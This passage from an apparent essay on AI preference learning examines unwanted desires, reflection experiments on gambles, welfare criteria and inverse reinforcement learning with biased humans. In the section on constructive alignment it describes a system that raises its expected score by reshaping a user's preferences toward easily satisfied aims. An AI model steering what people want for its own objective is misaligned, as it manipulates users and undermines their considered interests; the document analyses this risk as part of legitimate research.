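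Asking about the wish in two ways can also help. The attitudes people said they would like to have toward McDonald's predicted their plans better than the attitudes they thought they should have. A system could therefore ask the man whether he thinks he should stop being attracted to men, and also whether he would like to. If he says yes to the first and no to the second, the system has little reason to discount the attraction. But a man who has taken his church's teaching to heart will say yes to both and mean it, so the two questions help only with people who feel a difference between duty and desire.

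Psychiatrists already use a filter of this kind. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines on the assessment and pharmacological treatment of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder* explain that a patient does not have the disorder if his distress about his sexual behaviour comes only from moral or religious concerns. This is a sensible rule for deciding who is ill, but it doesn't imply that the patient's concerns are mistaken or that nobody should help him live by them.

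A vegetarian might wish that bacon didn't smell so good. Her wish depends entirely on a moral belief that she may have picked up from her friends, and the wish might well go away if she gave up the belief. Yet few people would say that she is a victim of social pressure or that her love of bacon reflects her true self. Anyone who would help her but refuse to help the gay man needs to identify a difference between the two cases that isn't just a preference for her morality over his.

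One such difference is how much the person could lose by acting on the wish. She would give up only a breakfast food if she lost her taste for bacon, but he may give up the chance of a partner he could love if he succeeds in suppressing his attraction. The evidence suggests he is more likely to spend years trying and fail. A system can take this into account without deciding whether his church is right. It should require stronger evidence that a wish is informed and lasting when the person could lose more by acting on it.

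The system can still do a good deal for him. If he asks not to see dating profiles, it can stop showing them, just as it would stop showing bacon recipes to the vegetarian. He can quickly reverse that decision, and he may be happy with a celibate life chosen for reasons of faith. If he asks for a programme to make him heterosexual, the system should tell him that such efforts rarely change attraction and are often associated with depression. It should not treat what he asks for as permanent, since most of the people Lefevor and colleagues found trying to change had stopped within two years.

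## What reflection does to people's choices

People who would help the heroin user lose her craving, but wouldn't help the gay man lose his attraction, often appeal to what each of them would endorse on reflection. A person endorses a desire on reflection if she would approve of having it after informed and unhurried thought. A fuller definition would specify what information she has, how long she thinks, what state she is in and what attitudes she starts from.

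Whether people want to be rid of a desire can depend on when they are asked, what they are told, how long they have to think and what they already believe. For example, a nurse who eats a bowl of ice cream at eleven most nights might tell a system at that hour, after a long shift, that she is glad to have something to look forward to. At eight the next morning, she might say she wishes she didn't want it. Telling her how much sugar is in the bowl could strengthen that wish, and reminding her that her doctor was happy with her last blood test could weaken it. If she has an hour to think, she may remember that the habit began when her mother was ill, which could push her either way. If she grew up believing that eating for comfort is weak, she may reach a different conclusion from a friend who has the same information, time to think and appetite.

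*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes the ideal as full deliberation without cognitive error. That helps with information and time but doesn't settle which state the nurse should be in or which attitudes she should start from. The paper also assumes that a choice made closer to the ideal is a better guide than one made further away, but accepts that this may be false. For example, someone who reads a lot about the dangers of sugar, and nothing else about food, knows more than before but may judge her supper less accurately.

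Thinking again at the wrong moment can also make things worse. *Four days later in Cincinnati* recounts how the writer William Burroughs planned to wean himself off heroin with a series of shrinking doses. Each time a dose was due, he reconsidered the plan and took more than he had allotted, leaving less for later. *Revising Commitments* (Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) reports a milder case in rural Malawi, where people could revise an earlier decision about when to receive a payment. They were more likely to move money towards the present if an earlier survey had found them present-biased, and if the first possible payment date was close. An AI system that always gave priority to a person's most recent revision would choose Burroughs's larger doses over his original plan.

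### Gambles that people reconsidered

The best experiments on reflection concern gambles. They grew out of an exchange in Paris in 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives the usual version, which has two pairs of gambles and is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which wins.

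| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First pair, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second pair, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second pair, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. But within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble a person takes. Under Savage's rule, the sure-thing principle, she should ignore those tickets, and without them the two pairs are identical. She should therefore choose the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times. Allais thought it reasonable to break the rule, since anyone who took the riskier gamble in the first pair and drew ticket 1 would know that she had thrown away a certain million. Savage had broken the rule too, but after thinking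 it over he decided that he had made a mistake.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would agree with Savage. In their first experiment, 29 people made the choices, read an argument for the side they hadn't taken, and chose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common response. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the rule as more convincing, yet most followed the rule in Allais's problem, a result that Benjamin and colleagues point out is puzzling.

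The first experiment was tiny and involved no real money, but a later repetition with 147 people and real payments had much the same result. About 41% of them broke the rule before reading an argument and about 41% did afterwards, but many individuals had switched. Of those who had broken the rule, 53% followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of those who had followed it, 36% switched to Allais's pattern after reading his. One argument persuaded more people than the other, so they weren't simply obeying. Still, a system that chose which argument a person read would have a lot of influence over her considered opinion.

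Benjamin and colleagues gave participants no arguments. They asked 596 Cornell students to make 37 imaginary choices between retirement investments, many of which were the same choice in a different format. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another might show it in a single stage with the same overall odds. When a student's answers to a matching pair differed, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. The student could change either answer, both or neither. The researchers also asked about some pairs that already agreed, to check whether people changed their answers just because they were invited to.

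Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the share of possible inconsistencies they committed fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. Students revised their answers 46% of the time when two answers conflicted, and only 1.9% when they already agreed. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the inconsistencies were mistakes. They admit that the wording may have nudged people, because students read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another.

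Students' reasons for changing their choices matter more to a value learner than the totals. Of the explanations they gave, 45.7% were "I made a mistake when I first chose" and 38.4% were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rule. But the second answer suggests that reflection changed the preference. If so, the revised choice is poor evidence of what the student wanted at the start of the experiment.

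Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people reject the rule as well as the choice. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six standard rules of choice. Under one rule, anyone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% wanted each rule, while only about 10% wanted its opposite, such as picking C over A in the same situation. The researchers included the opposites to catch people who would agree to anything.

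Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had asked for a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't (30% against 24%, a difference that could be chance). The researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. They repeated the test online with 500 people and one rule, which was similar to the one Savage broke. The table leaves out the few cases in which people did something else.

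| Choices conflicted with | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, in the laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposite rules, in the laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| One standard rule, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results support Savage. People changed their choices much more often than they dropped a standard rule, and they treated the silly rules differently. But how often they changed their choices varied widely between rules. They did so in 79% of conflicts with the rule that they should choose the same way when a question is repeated, but in only 34% of conflicts with the rule related to Savage's. Tiredness may explain many of the conflicts that people left unresolved, since the share rose from 31% at the first opportunity to 40% at the last.

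The online results are more worrying because people were as willing to bring their choices into line with a silly rule as with a sensible one, so some of the apparent corrections were probably deference or confusion. The less careful thinkers were also the ones who tended to side with the sensible rule. Among people with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning, 36% changed their choices and 17% dropped the rule, while those with above-average scores split about evenly between the two. An AI system that pointed out users' inconsistencies and treated their revised answers as their true preferences would sometimes be wrong, because some users would have changed their answers only to be agreeable.

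### Three verdicts on a bowl of ice cream

Welfare economists must decide how to treat a person's conflicting choices when nobody can ask her to reconsider. Suppose the nurse gets $4 worth of pleasure from her ice cream at once and loses $5 worth of sleep and health later, and her β is 0.6. In the morning, tonight's bowl is worth 0.6 × (4 − 5) = −0.6 to her, so she plans to skip it. At eleven that night, it is worth 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so she eats it.

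The *long-run criterion* measures her welfare with β set to 1. The bowl is then worth 4 − 5 = −1, so she would be better off without it, and a system should help her stick to her plan. The main reason for favoring her plan is that she takes the same view of tonight's bowl on every earlier day and changes it only when she is about to eat it. She will eat any bowl that gives her more than $3 of pleasure, but under this criterion that is a mistake only if the bowl gives her less than $5. On an evening when the ice cream would give her $6 of pleasure, she should eat it.

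But the criterion assumes that the extra weight she puts on the present is an error. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that people commonly consider some ways of caring about time rational and others irrational, but that the distinction is surprisingly hard to justify. At eleven, the nurse could defend this extra weight by saying that she is tired now and had just slept when she made the plan at breakfast.

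In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as clearly better for a person than another only if she never picks the other when both are available. The nurse picks the ice cream at eleven and rejects it at eight, so neither choice settles which is better for her. But if she prefers chocolate to vanilla at both times, a system ordering ice cream for her should order chocolate.

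Bernheim and Rangel would disregard one of the nurse's choices if there were independent evidence that she had misunderstood it. If she thought the tub held frozen yoghurt, her choice to eat it would be weak evidence that she wanted ice cream. Changing her mind is not enough, because it doesn't show which choice was the mistake. Robinson and Berridge's theory might supply independent evidence about cocaine, if an AI system could tell that a particular user was sensitised, but applying it to the nurse's ice cream would be a stretch. Bernheim and Rangel's approach therefore protects her from a meddling system, but it doesn't help her on the many nights when her only problem is that she wants two incompatible things.

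In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the search for a hidden true preference. They think many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly consistent agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that removing the errors would reveal the agent's real preferences. Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe in such an agent. Someone with perfect attention, memory and self-control might still want cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is, without having reasoned badly. If they are right, a system could correct for the nurse's tiredness, her habits and the advertisement on the freezer door and still find no settled view about ice cream.

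Savage changed his mind when he discovered an error in his own preferences. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden argue in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that this doesn't show that scientists can identify errors in other people's preferences. Savage corrected himself by applying a principle he already accepted, but Allais had nothing to correct because he didn't accept that principle.

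The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues quote, has a good reply to the larger criticism. He argues that economists can talk about a person's error-free preferences without supposing that these exist inside her head. Such preferences are an account of what matters most to her, which she can affirm or dispute. A system could tell the nurse that she seems to care more about sleeping well than about ice cream, and she could disagree. Her answer is part of the evidence, so the system has to ask her and can't just calculate her preferences from her shopping.

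All three approaches concern whether she should eat the ice cream. She might be better off skipping it and still like wanting it.

### Wishes about wishes

The psychologist Keith Stanovich adds a third level to the case of the smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. The smoker, John, may compare his wish with his craving and find that he cares more about the wish. This third-order judgement supports his second-order one and gives him more reason to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he finds that he cares more about smoking, Stanovich suspects that he will make no serious attempt to quit and that his wish may fade.

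This second John is a problem for the claim that people would, on reflection, endorse their wish to be rid of a desire. His wish is sincere and, unlike that of the man who blamed the devil, needn't rest on a false belief. He has thought about the wish and found that it doesn't matter much to him. A system with information only about this second-order wish would give it more weight than he does.

At higher levels, a person can also want to be rid of the second-order wish itself. The nurse may be sick of feeling guilty and wish she could want ice cream without wishing that she didn't. If a learner should give unwanted desires less weight, it should discount her wish to be rid of the craving, but that wish was its reason for discounting the craving.

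There is no obvious reason a person couldn't also have third-order desires, about her second-order ones. If a second-order desire has authority because it judges a first-order one, a third-order desire should have authority over both, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with one of her desires, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so she needn't consider them. Watson called this arbitrary, because refusing to question a desire further doesn't give it any special authority.

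Stanovich thinks three levels is a realistic limit for most people, so a learner wouldn't have to keep asking questions indefinitely. But someone may stop at the second level either because she is satisfied with her answer or because she can't keep track of the third. Stanovich doesn't give any level automatic priority, and thinks people should use each to criticise the others. A learner that followed him would ask John how much his wish matters to him compared with smoking, instead of giving the wish priority because of its level.

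Other philosophers, such as Heathwood (2019) in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she actually wants, rather than what she would want under ideal conditions. Heathwood calls theories based on ideal conditions untenable, although he doesn't defend that claim there. One reason to agree with him, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Railton, is that what is good for someone must be able to engage her. A perfectly informed version of the nurse might want to spend her evenings on bone-strengthening exercises. If the real nurse has no interest in them, it is hard to see why doing them would satisfy her.

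Actual desires often depend on mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for the wrong box when he wants the diamond, which is in box B. A system could give him box B by following his actual desire for the diamond, without consulting an idealised Fred. Following actual desires and following idealised ones lead to different choices only when reflection would give a person a new aim or take away an old one, instead of showing her a better way to get what she already wants.

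Heathwood does exclude some actual desires. He counts only genuine attraction to something, not a mere disposition to pursue it. One of his examples is a smoker who resolves to quit, spends a month craving cigarettes almost constantly, and never gives in. Judging by his choices, he most wanted not to smoke, so a theory that counted every desire equally would imply that he had a good month. He would say it was dreadful. Someone who idealises desires might reply that the month was worthwhile for the sake of his later health. Heathwood therefore imagines that the smoker dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, so quitting never benefits him. Heathwood would say that the man was genuinely attracted to cigarettes all month, but not to abstaining.

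Heathwood's view almost reverses the argument for giving unwanted desires less weight. The smoker's craving counts if cigarettes appeal to him, but his wish to be rid of it counts only if a life without the craving appeals to him, not if he merely believes he ought to want one. Heathwood is open to counting second-order desires but gives them no priority. His view would still exclude some drug use, because the cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless were disposed to get the drug without any apparent attraction to it. A theory of what makes a life go well also doesn't settle what an AI system should do when someone asks for help. The smoker could have a dreadful month while quitting and still be right to want the cigarettes kept out of his reach.

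### Where reflection settles and where it doesn't

If reflection led each person to one stable answer, disputes about how she should reflect would matter much less. Benjamin and colleagues came closest to testing whether it does, by putting students through eight rounds of revision over two sessions. The median number of inconsistencies fell from six at the start to two at the end of the first session and one at the end of the second, and about a third of the students finished with none. The number was still falling when the experiment ended, so nobody knows where it would have stopped.

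Reflection removed most of the contradictions within each session but only about a fifth of the disagreement between the two sessions. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both, 72.5% of choices matched across sessions before revision and 77.7% matched after. Some of the remaining disagreement is harmless because many of the gambles were almost equally good. But a system that treated the students' revised choices from the first session as final would have been wrong about more than one in five of those choices a few weeks later.

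One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Students sometimes chose differently at a later stage if they had turned down a safe investment to get there. They did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, perhaps because they cared about what they had given up. Descriptions can also keep influencing people who realize that they describe the same options. Benjamin and colleagues cite two experiments in which people chose between treatments or policies that the researchers described by the lives they would save, the lives they would lose, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who took the risky option fell between the shares for each description alone. This doesn't show that either of the original answers was mistaken.

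These results apply poorly to cravings. A student who has misread a two-stage gamble can see the error once someone points it out, and fix it with a click. A smoker usually knows that he planned not to smoke, so he learns nothing from a reminder. He can also change his opinion of his craving without changing the craving. The closest test involving time concerns money. Shane Frederick and Daniel Read studied people's tendency to be much less patient about $10 than about $1,000, which some economists regard as an error. People who considered both sums together were just as inconsistent as people who considered them separately.

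No experiment of this kind seems to have asked people to reconsider a craving or a habit, but the design would be easy to borrow. Researchers could show the shopper who swapped her oranges for crisps both of her choices and let her change her original order, the swap or neither. They would need to ask her when she was hungry and again when she was full, because her answers might differ, just as patients put a higher price on buprenorphine while craving it. They would also need to ask separately whether she wished she didn't want the crisps.

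Until someone runs such an experiment, there is most reason to expect reflection to converge when a choice rests on a mistake, such as a miscalculated probability or a misread label. There is much less reason to expect it for desires that come and go with hunger, fatigue or withdrawal.

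## Whether a learner can tell an unwanted desire from a wanted one

Suppose a woman wishes she had no urge to scroll through videos at night, and would still wish it after thinking it over for as long as she liked. In her case, the first two premises of the argument for giving unwanted desires less weight are true. The third premise is that a learner can infer her wish from data, but the data may show only that she opened an app at ten and closed it at midnight.

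Another woman with the same record may love the videos. A third may be bored, and would close the app at once if a friend rang. A learner that sees only the records will treat them alike, and more nights of the same record won't help it tell them apart.

### Two stories that fit every choice

Computer scientists call the attempt to work out someone's goals from her behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Her behaviour depends on two things the learner can't see: what she values, and how she gets from her values to a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second her planner, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. If R is her values, p her planner and π what she would do in every possible situation, then

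p(R) = π

At best, the learner knows a person's policy π, which is how they would act in every situation. But for any set of values, some planner (a way of turning values into actions) would produce exactly that behaviour, so behaviour alone can't rule out any values.

This can happen with ordinary planners. Suppose the woman blocks the app at breakfast, then unblocks it at ten that evening and scrolls. One possible explanation is that she has the same present focus as the nurse with the ice cream (a β of 0.6), and that an evening's scrolling gives her 4 points of pleasure but loses her 5 points of sleep and good temper the next day. The scrolling is then worth −0.6 to her at breakfast and 1 at ten, the same values the nurse placed on the bowl of ice cream.

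In the other story she has no present focus, and the harm is only 3 points. At breakfast she can't imagine how much she will want to unwind, so she expects only 60% of the 4 points of pleasure. An evening of scrolling therefore seems worth 0.6 × 4 − 3 = −0.6, and she blocks the app. At ten she feels the full pleasure, so scrolling is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and she scrolls.

She behaves the same way in both stories, but scrolling leaves her 1 point worse off in the first and 1 point better off in the second. Her behavior would also match on evenings with more or less pleasure, as long as the harm in the second story is always 60% of the harm in the first. A system that relied on the first story would help her keep the app blocked, and one that relied on the second would tell her to stop blocking it.

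When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help, measuring a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account of a person's values and planner must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Some absurd accounts are hardly longer than that description, such as that she values doing exactly what she does and always does what she values, or that she values nothing and just happens to behave this way.

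A learner also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of someone's behaviour from its reverse. If a woman values sleep and plans fairly well, her behaviour also fits someone who hates sleep and plans so badly that she keeps getting it. The second account is almost as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs, which reverse her values and her planning.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the accounts people would find sensible are more complicated than the absurd ones.

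Nobody would believe that the woman hates sleep and gets it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that people judge one another using shared assumptions about what humans tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, and a learner needs some too. Learning values may still be possible, but their argument shows that someone has to choose the assumptions, because they can't be worked out from behaviour alone, however much of it the learner observes.

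### Telling the learner which mistake to expect

One approach is to assume a particular bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, considered someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner could predict her behavior well without knowing what she values. They assumed that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Under this assumption, as under the β formula, people change their minds as a reward gets close.

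The simulated people walk around a small map looking for lunch. From a distance, Alice prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but her shortest route passes the doughnut shop, and she gives in when she reaches it. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route to the café. The learner models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and carelessness, and calculates how well each would explain the observed route.

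In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A learner that assumed no such bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as a random slip. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café.

This improves on counting lunches, but 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss. Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that the learner or the judges were right, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard. The routes also had other possible explanations. Alice might not have known that a nearer doughnut shop was open, and Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. When people had no background information, they offered explanations like these more often than temptation.

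Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, because nobody knows a real person's values well enough to check a learner's answer. A learner that treated a systematically biased person as rational apart from random slips sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but got its strength wrong still did better than one that assumed she was rational.

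Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person's actions can reveal more about what she wants than a rational person's. In their driving example, a rational driver stays in the same lane whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals this by starting to overtake on the wrong side. Similarly, a woman who keeps blocking and unblocking an app reveals more than one who only scrolls, provided the learner knows why she does it.

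How nearly right does the assumed bias have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the values a learner infers. Their proof uses a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the choices the learner happens to see, which would be very bad luck. They also found a condition under which

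average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

where c is larger when her behaviour narrows down her values more sharply. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more rewarding never makes her less likely to choose it. Under that condition, a better model of people puts a tighter limit on the error. But Hong and colleagues assume that a perfect model would have only one best answer. They set aside the problem of the two breakfast stories in order to study a different one.

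Even a learner that models a person's bias exactly right can fail to tell an unwanted desire from a wanted one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone for whom joining a gym is worth −1, the effort of exercising is worth −16, and the later benefit is worth 30. She divides the value of anything one step away by two and anything two steps away by three. When she joins, her plan to exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

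Suppose a second woman has the same discounting but likes being a member, which is worth 1 to her. Exercise would be worth −1.5 to her at the time and 1 later. Joining is worth 1 to her, as it is to the first woman, and at the gym exercising is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1, so she also goes home. But if we remove the discounting to find out what would be best for each of them, the first should exercise and the second should go home.

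Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every setting of the type they study, even with unlimited data. It is a problem for any system that tries to infer from a present-focused person's behaviour what she would choose without the present focus. Their proof concerns behaviour in one fixed setting, though, and observing behaviour in a new setting may help. For example, if the gym offered a single class next week without membership, the first woman would book it and the second wouldn't.

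### An impulsive and a reflective user

Companies that run video feeds have to use huge records of what people watch to guess what they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that such records mostly capture fast, emotional reactions, so an algorithm trained on them learns people's reactive rather than considered behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out the consequences even when a company sincerely wants its users to be happy.

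They divide the user into an impulsive system and a reflective one. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive system is hooked, in which case she watches the next item without deciding to. They call p the feed's moreishness. There is also a probability q, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more. Until it has had enough, an item is worth v̄ to it on average, and after that an item is worth nothing. W is what she could have gained by doing something else in the time an item takes. If she opens the app, the average value of a session to her reflective system, S, and the average number of items she watches, T, are

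S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time she wanted to spend, and the second covers the time she stayed after she'd had enough. Suppose v̄ is 2 and W is 1. The company starts with the first feed in the table and tries two changes.

| Feed | p | q | Items watched (T) | Value to her (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
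| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More worth watching | 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine, so a company that looked only at average session length couldn't tell them apart. But one removes three quarters of the value she got from the app, and the other nearly doubles it. If the company raised p to 0.9 instead, S would be −4. Her sessions would keep getting longer until she stopped opening the app, which she would do because the reflective system foresees how the session would go.

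How much a feed is worth to a user also depends on what else she could be doing. If the user of the more moreish feed had almost nothing else to do, so that W was only 0.2, the same nine items would be worth 8.2 to her instead of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data. A company could ask users how satisfied they were after a session and compare their answers with the session's length. In the more moreish feed, a session is worth 1 on average however long it lasts. In the feed that is more worth watching, a one-item session is worth 1 and a ten-item session about 7.4. The company could also ask how long people had meant to stay, or check whether fewer people open the app as sessions get longer. Or it could insert a break, and if many users leave as soon as they reach it, they had probably been staying without deciding to.

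All of this assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state this assumption openly, and it means that the impulsive system's pleasure doesn't count. In the more moreish feed, the user watches four items after her reflective system has had enough, and they leave her 4 points worse off. If we also counted 1.5 points of pleasure from each, they would leave her 2 points better off. The company couldn't learn from any survey whether to count that pleasure. The model also leaves out whether she minds being hooked.

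### What it costs to correct a feed

Perhaps the learner doesn't need to tell unwanted desires from wanted ones, because users can correct it by skipping what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user has to look for skipping to be worthwhile.

In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works. She also loves a certain singer, whose songs distract her but keep her listening for longer. Her reflective system controls whether she starts listening, and her impulsive system controls when she stops. The algorithm is built to maximize her listening time, so it offers the singer. If she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

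Suppose there are enough other users who want the singer that an occasional refusal won't change the algorithm's mind. Write b for the value of the calm music to her and a for the value of the singer. She will refuse the singer only if the number of recommendations she looks ahead is more than

b / (b − a)

If the calm music is worth 10 to a user and the singer 8, she will turn the singer down only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, she has to look more than ten ahead. A user who doesn't look that far will accept the singer every time, and her record will look like that of someone who never wanted anything else. A learner that relied on users to correct it would miss many of the people who find it hardest to act on their long-term interests.

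A button for showing disinterest helps, even if it takes some effort to press, because it lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without turning down every song she would have enjoyed. Suppose pressing it loses her 1 point, the singer is worth 8, and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. She then has to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of five.

Shirali assumes that users know how much each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies. In practice, users know less and algorithms have less information. The woman in the example also doesn't want to stop loving the singer, whom she may want to hear all evening after work. A system that treated her refusals as a sign of an unwanted desire would be wrong about her, though it would be right to play something else until she finishes at five.

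### Judging by what people end up wanting

The proposals so far treat a person's values as fixed and try to find them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems also change what people want, so designers should judge a system by how people's preferences develop. One of their five requirements is reflective endorsement. Call everything that happens to a person up to time T her history, τ, and her preferences at the end θ_T. The system is acceptable only if

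D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is how dissatisfied she is with her history, judged by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

Suppose a system can change the preferences of the woman who wishes she didn't want to scroll. It could weaken her urge until she no longer felt it, or it could persuade her to stop minding it, so that she became as content as Frankfurt's willing addict. Either way, she would end up satisfied and D would be close to zero. This requirement doesn't distinguish the two changes, because both would produce the approval the designers were checking for.

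A system might choose the second change without anyone intending it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that assigns a high probability to one account of a person's values, but a small probability to the possibility that her behaviour after the system changed it would reveal what she really values. Changing her then raises the system's expected score if it can give her new aims that are very easy to satisfy and that do little harm by her old values. For example, teaching a woman to enjoy the videos the system already has may be much easier than finding her something better to do.

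Kanwal and Tran combine final approval with limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as no intervention. These limits would stop the most drastic changes, but they could also block a change the person wants and allow one she doesn't. Suppose someone wants to lose an urge, and removing it would move her preferences 8 units, while removing her objection to it would move them 3. A limit of 5 would forbid the first change and allow the second.

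Their other requirements help only a little. One is that her preferences should fit together, which they would whether she lost the desire or stopped minding it. Another is that the system shouldn't add to her factual errors, but she could stop minding the desire without believing anything false. The last is that a system unsure of her aims should keep her options open, which gives some protection if it leaves her able to change her mind.

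Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention isn't good enough for addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may keep her trapped. They suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for educational software. A good counsellor might serve as the baseline for addiction, but the designers would have to decide which counsellors are good, and that depends partly on which desires they think people should lose.

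### Evidence that could separate the stories

Each kind of evidence about the woman who scrolls until midnight could rule out some of the explanations for her scrolling, but only if the learner also assumes something about her.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What the learner must assume |
|---|---|---|
| She blocks the app every morning for weeks | Her morning and evening preferences conflict | Her morning forecast is accurate, and nobody is pressing her to do it |
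| She forecasts her enjoyment, then rates it that night | Whether she underestimates the pleasure in advance | She uses the scale in the same way both times |
| A friend invites her out at ten | Whether she scrolls for lack of anything better | She feels free to refuse |
| The app stops playing videos automatically | Whether she was staying without deciding to | She judges better after a pause |
| She says whether she would rather not have the urge | Whether she objects to the urge itself | She knows her own mind and answers sincerely |
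| Researchers measure her brain activity | Whether the urge is stronger than her enjoyment explains | They know what the activity means |

Comparing her forecasts with her later ratings would distinguish between the two explanations in the breakfast example. If present focus is the problem, she should forecast 4 points of pleasure and later report 4. If she can't imagine the evening properly, she should forecast 2.4 but still report 4. An experience-sampling study could collect these answers cheaply.

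Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker player called Alice to explain why looking inside a person might help. Alice bets against Bob. She either wants his money and thinks she has the better hand, or wants to flatter him by losing and thinks he has the better hand. Her bet is the same in both cases. If we could read the steps of her reasoning, we could see whether she was hoping to win, but only if we knew which part of it stood for winning. Brain researchers face the same difficulty with the woman's urge to scroll.

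Only asking her directly addresses whether she wants to be rid of the urge. Her answer is still behaviour, so in principle it fits any values, including those of someone who always says the opposite of what she means. We ignore that possibility because we assume that people usually mean what they say. This is one of the safest assumptions a learner could make, but it is less safe when the person is ashamed of the desire or thinks she knows what answer is expected.

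If she says she would rather not have the urge, her forecasts are accurate, and she stays home scrolling when friends invite her out, the learner could reasonably stop treating her two hours a night as a measure of how much she values the videos. If she says she is happy to have the urge but keeps blocking the app, the learner should believe her about the urge and help her block it.

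## Systems that have tried to serve what people ideally want

If a system doesn't treat a woman's two hours of scrolling as a measure of what she values, it needs another way to choose what to show her. A few researchers have built systems that recommend what people wish they wanted. Others have studied what happens when an AI assistant gives people whatever they approve of at the time.

### The article people would ideally want to read

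Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues began by showing 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles (*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, 2023). Participants rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also answered two questions on 100-point scales: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" The questions resemble the scales for actual and ideal attitudes, which one of the researchers had helped develop.

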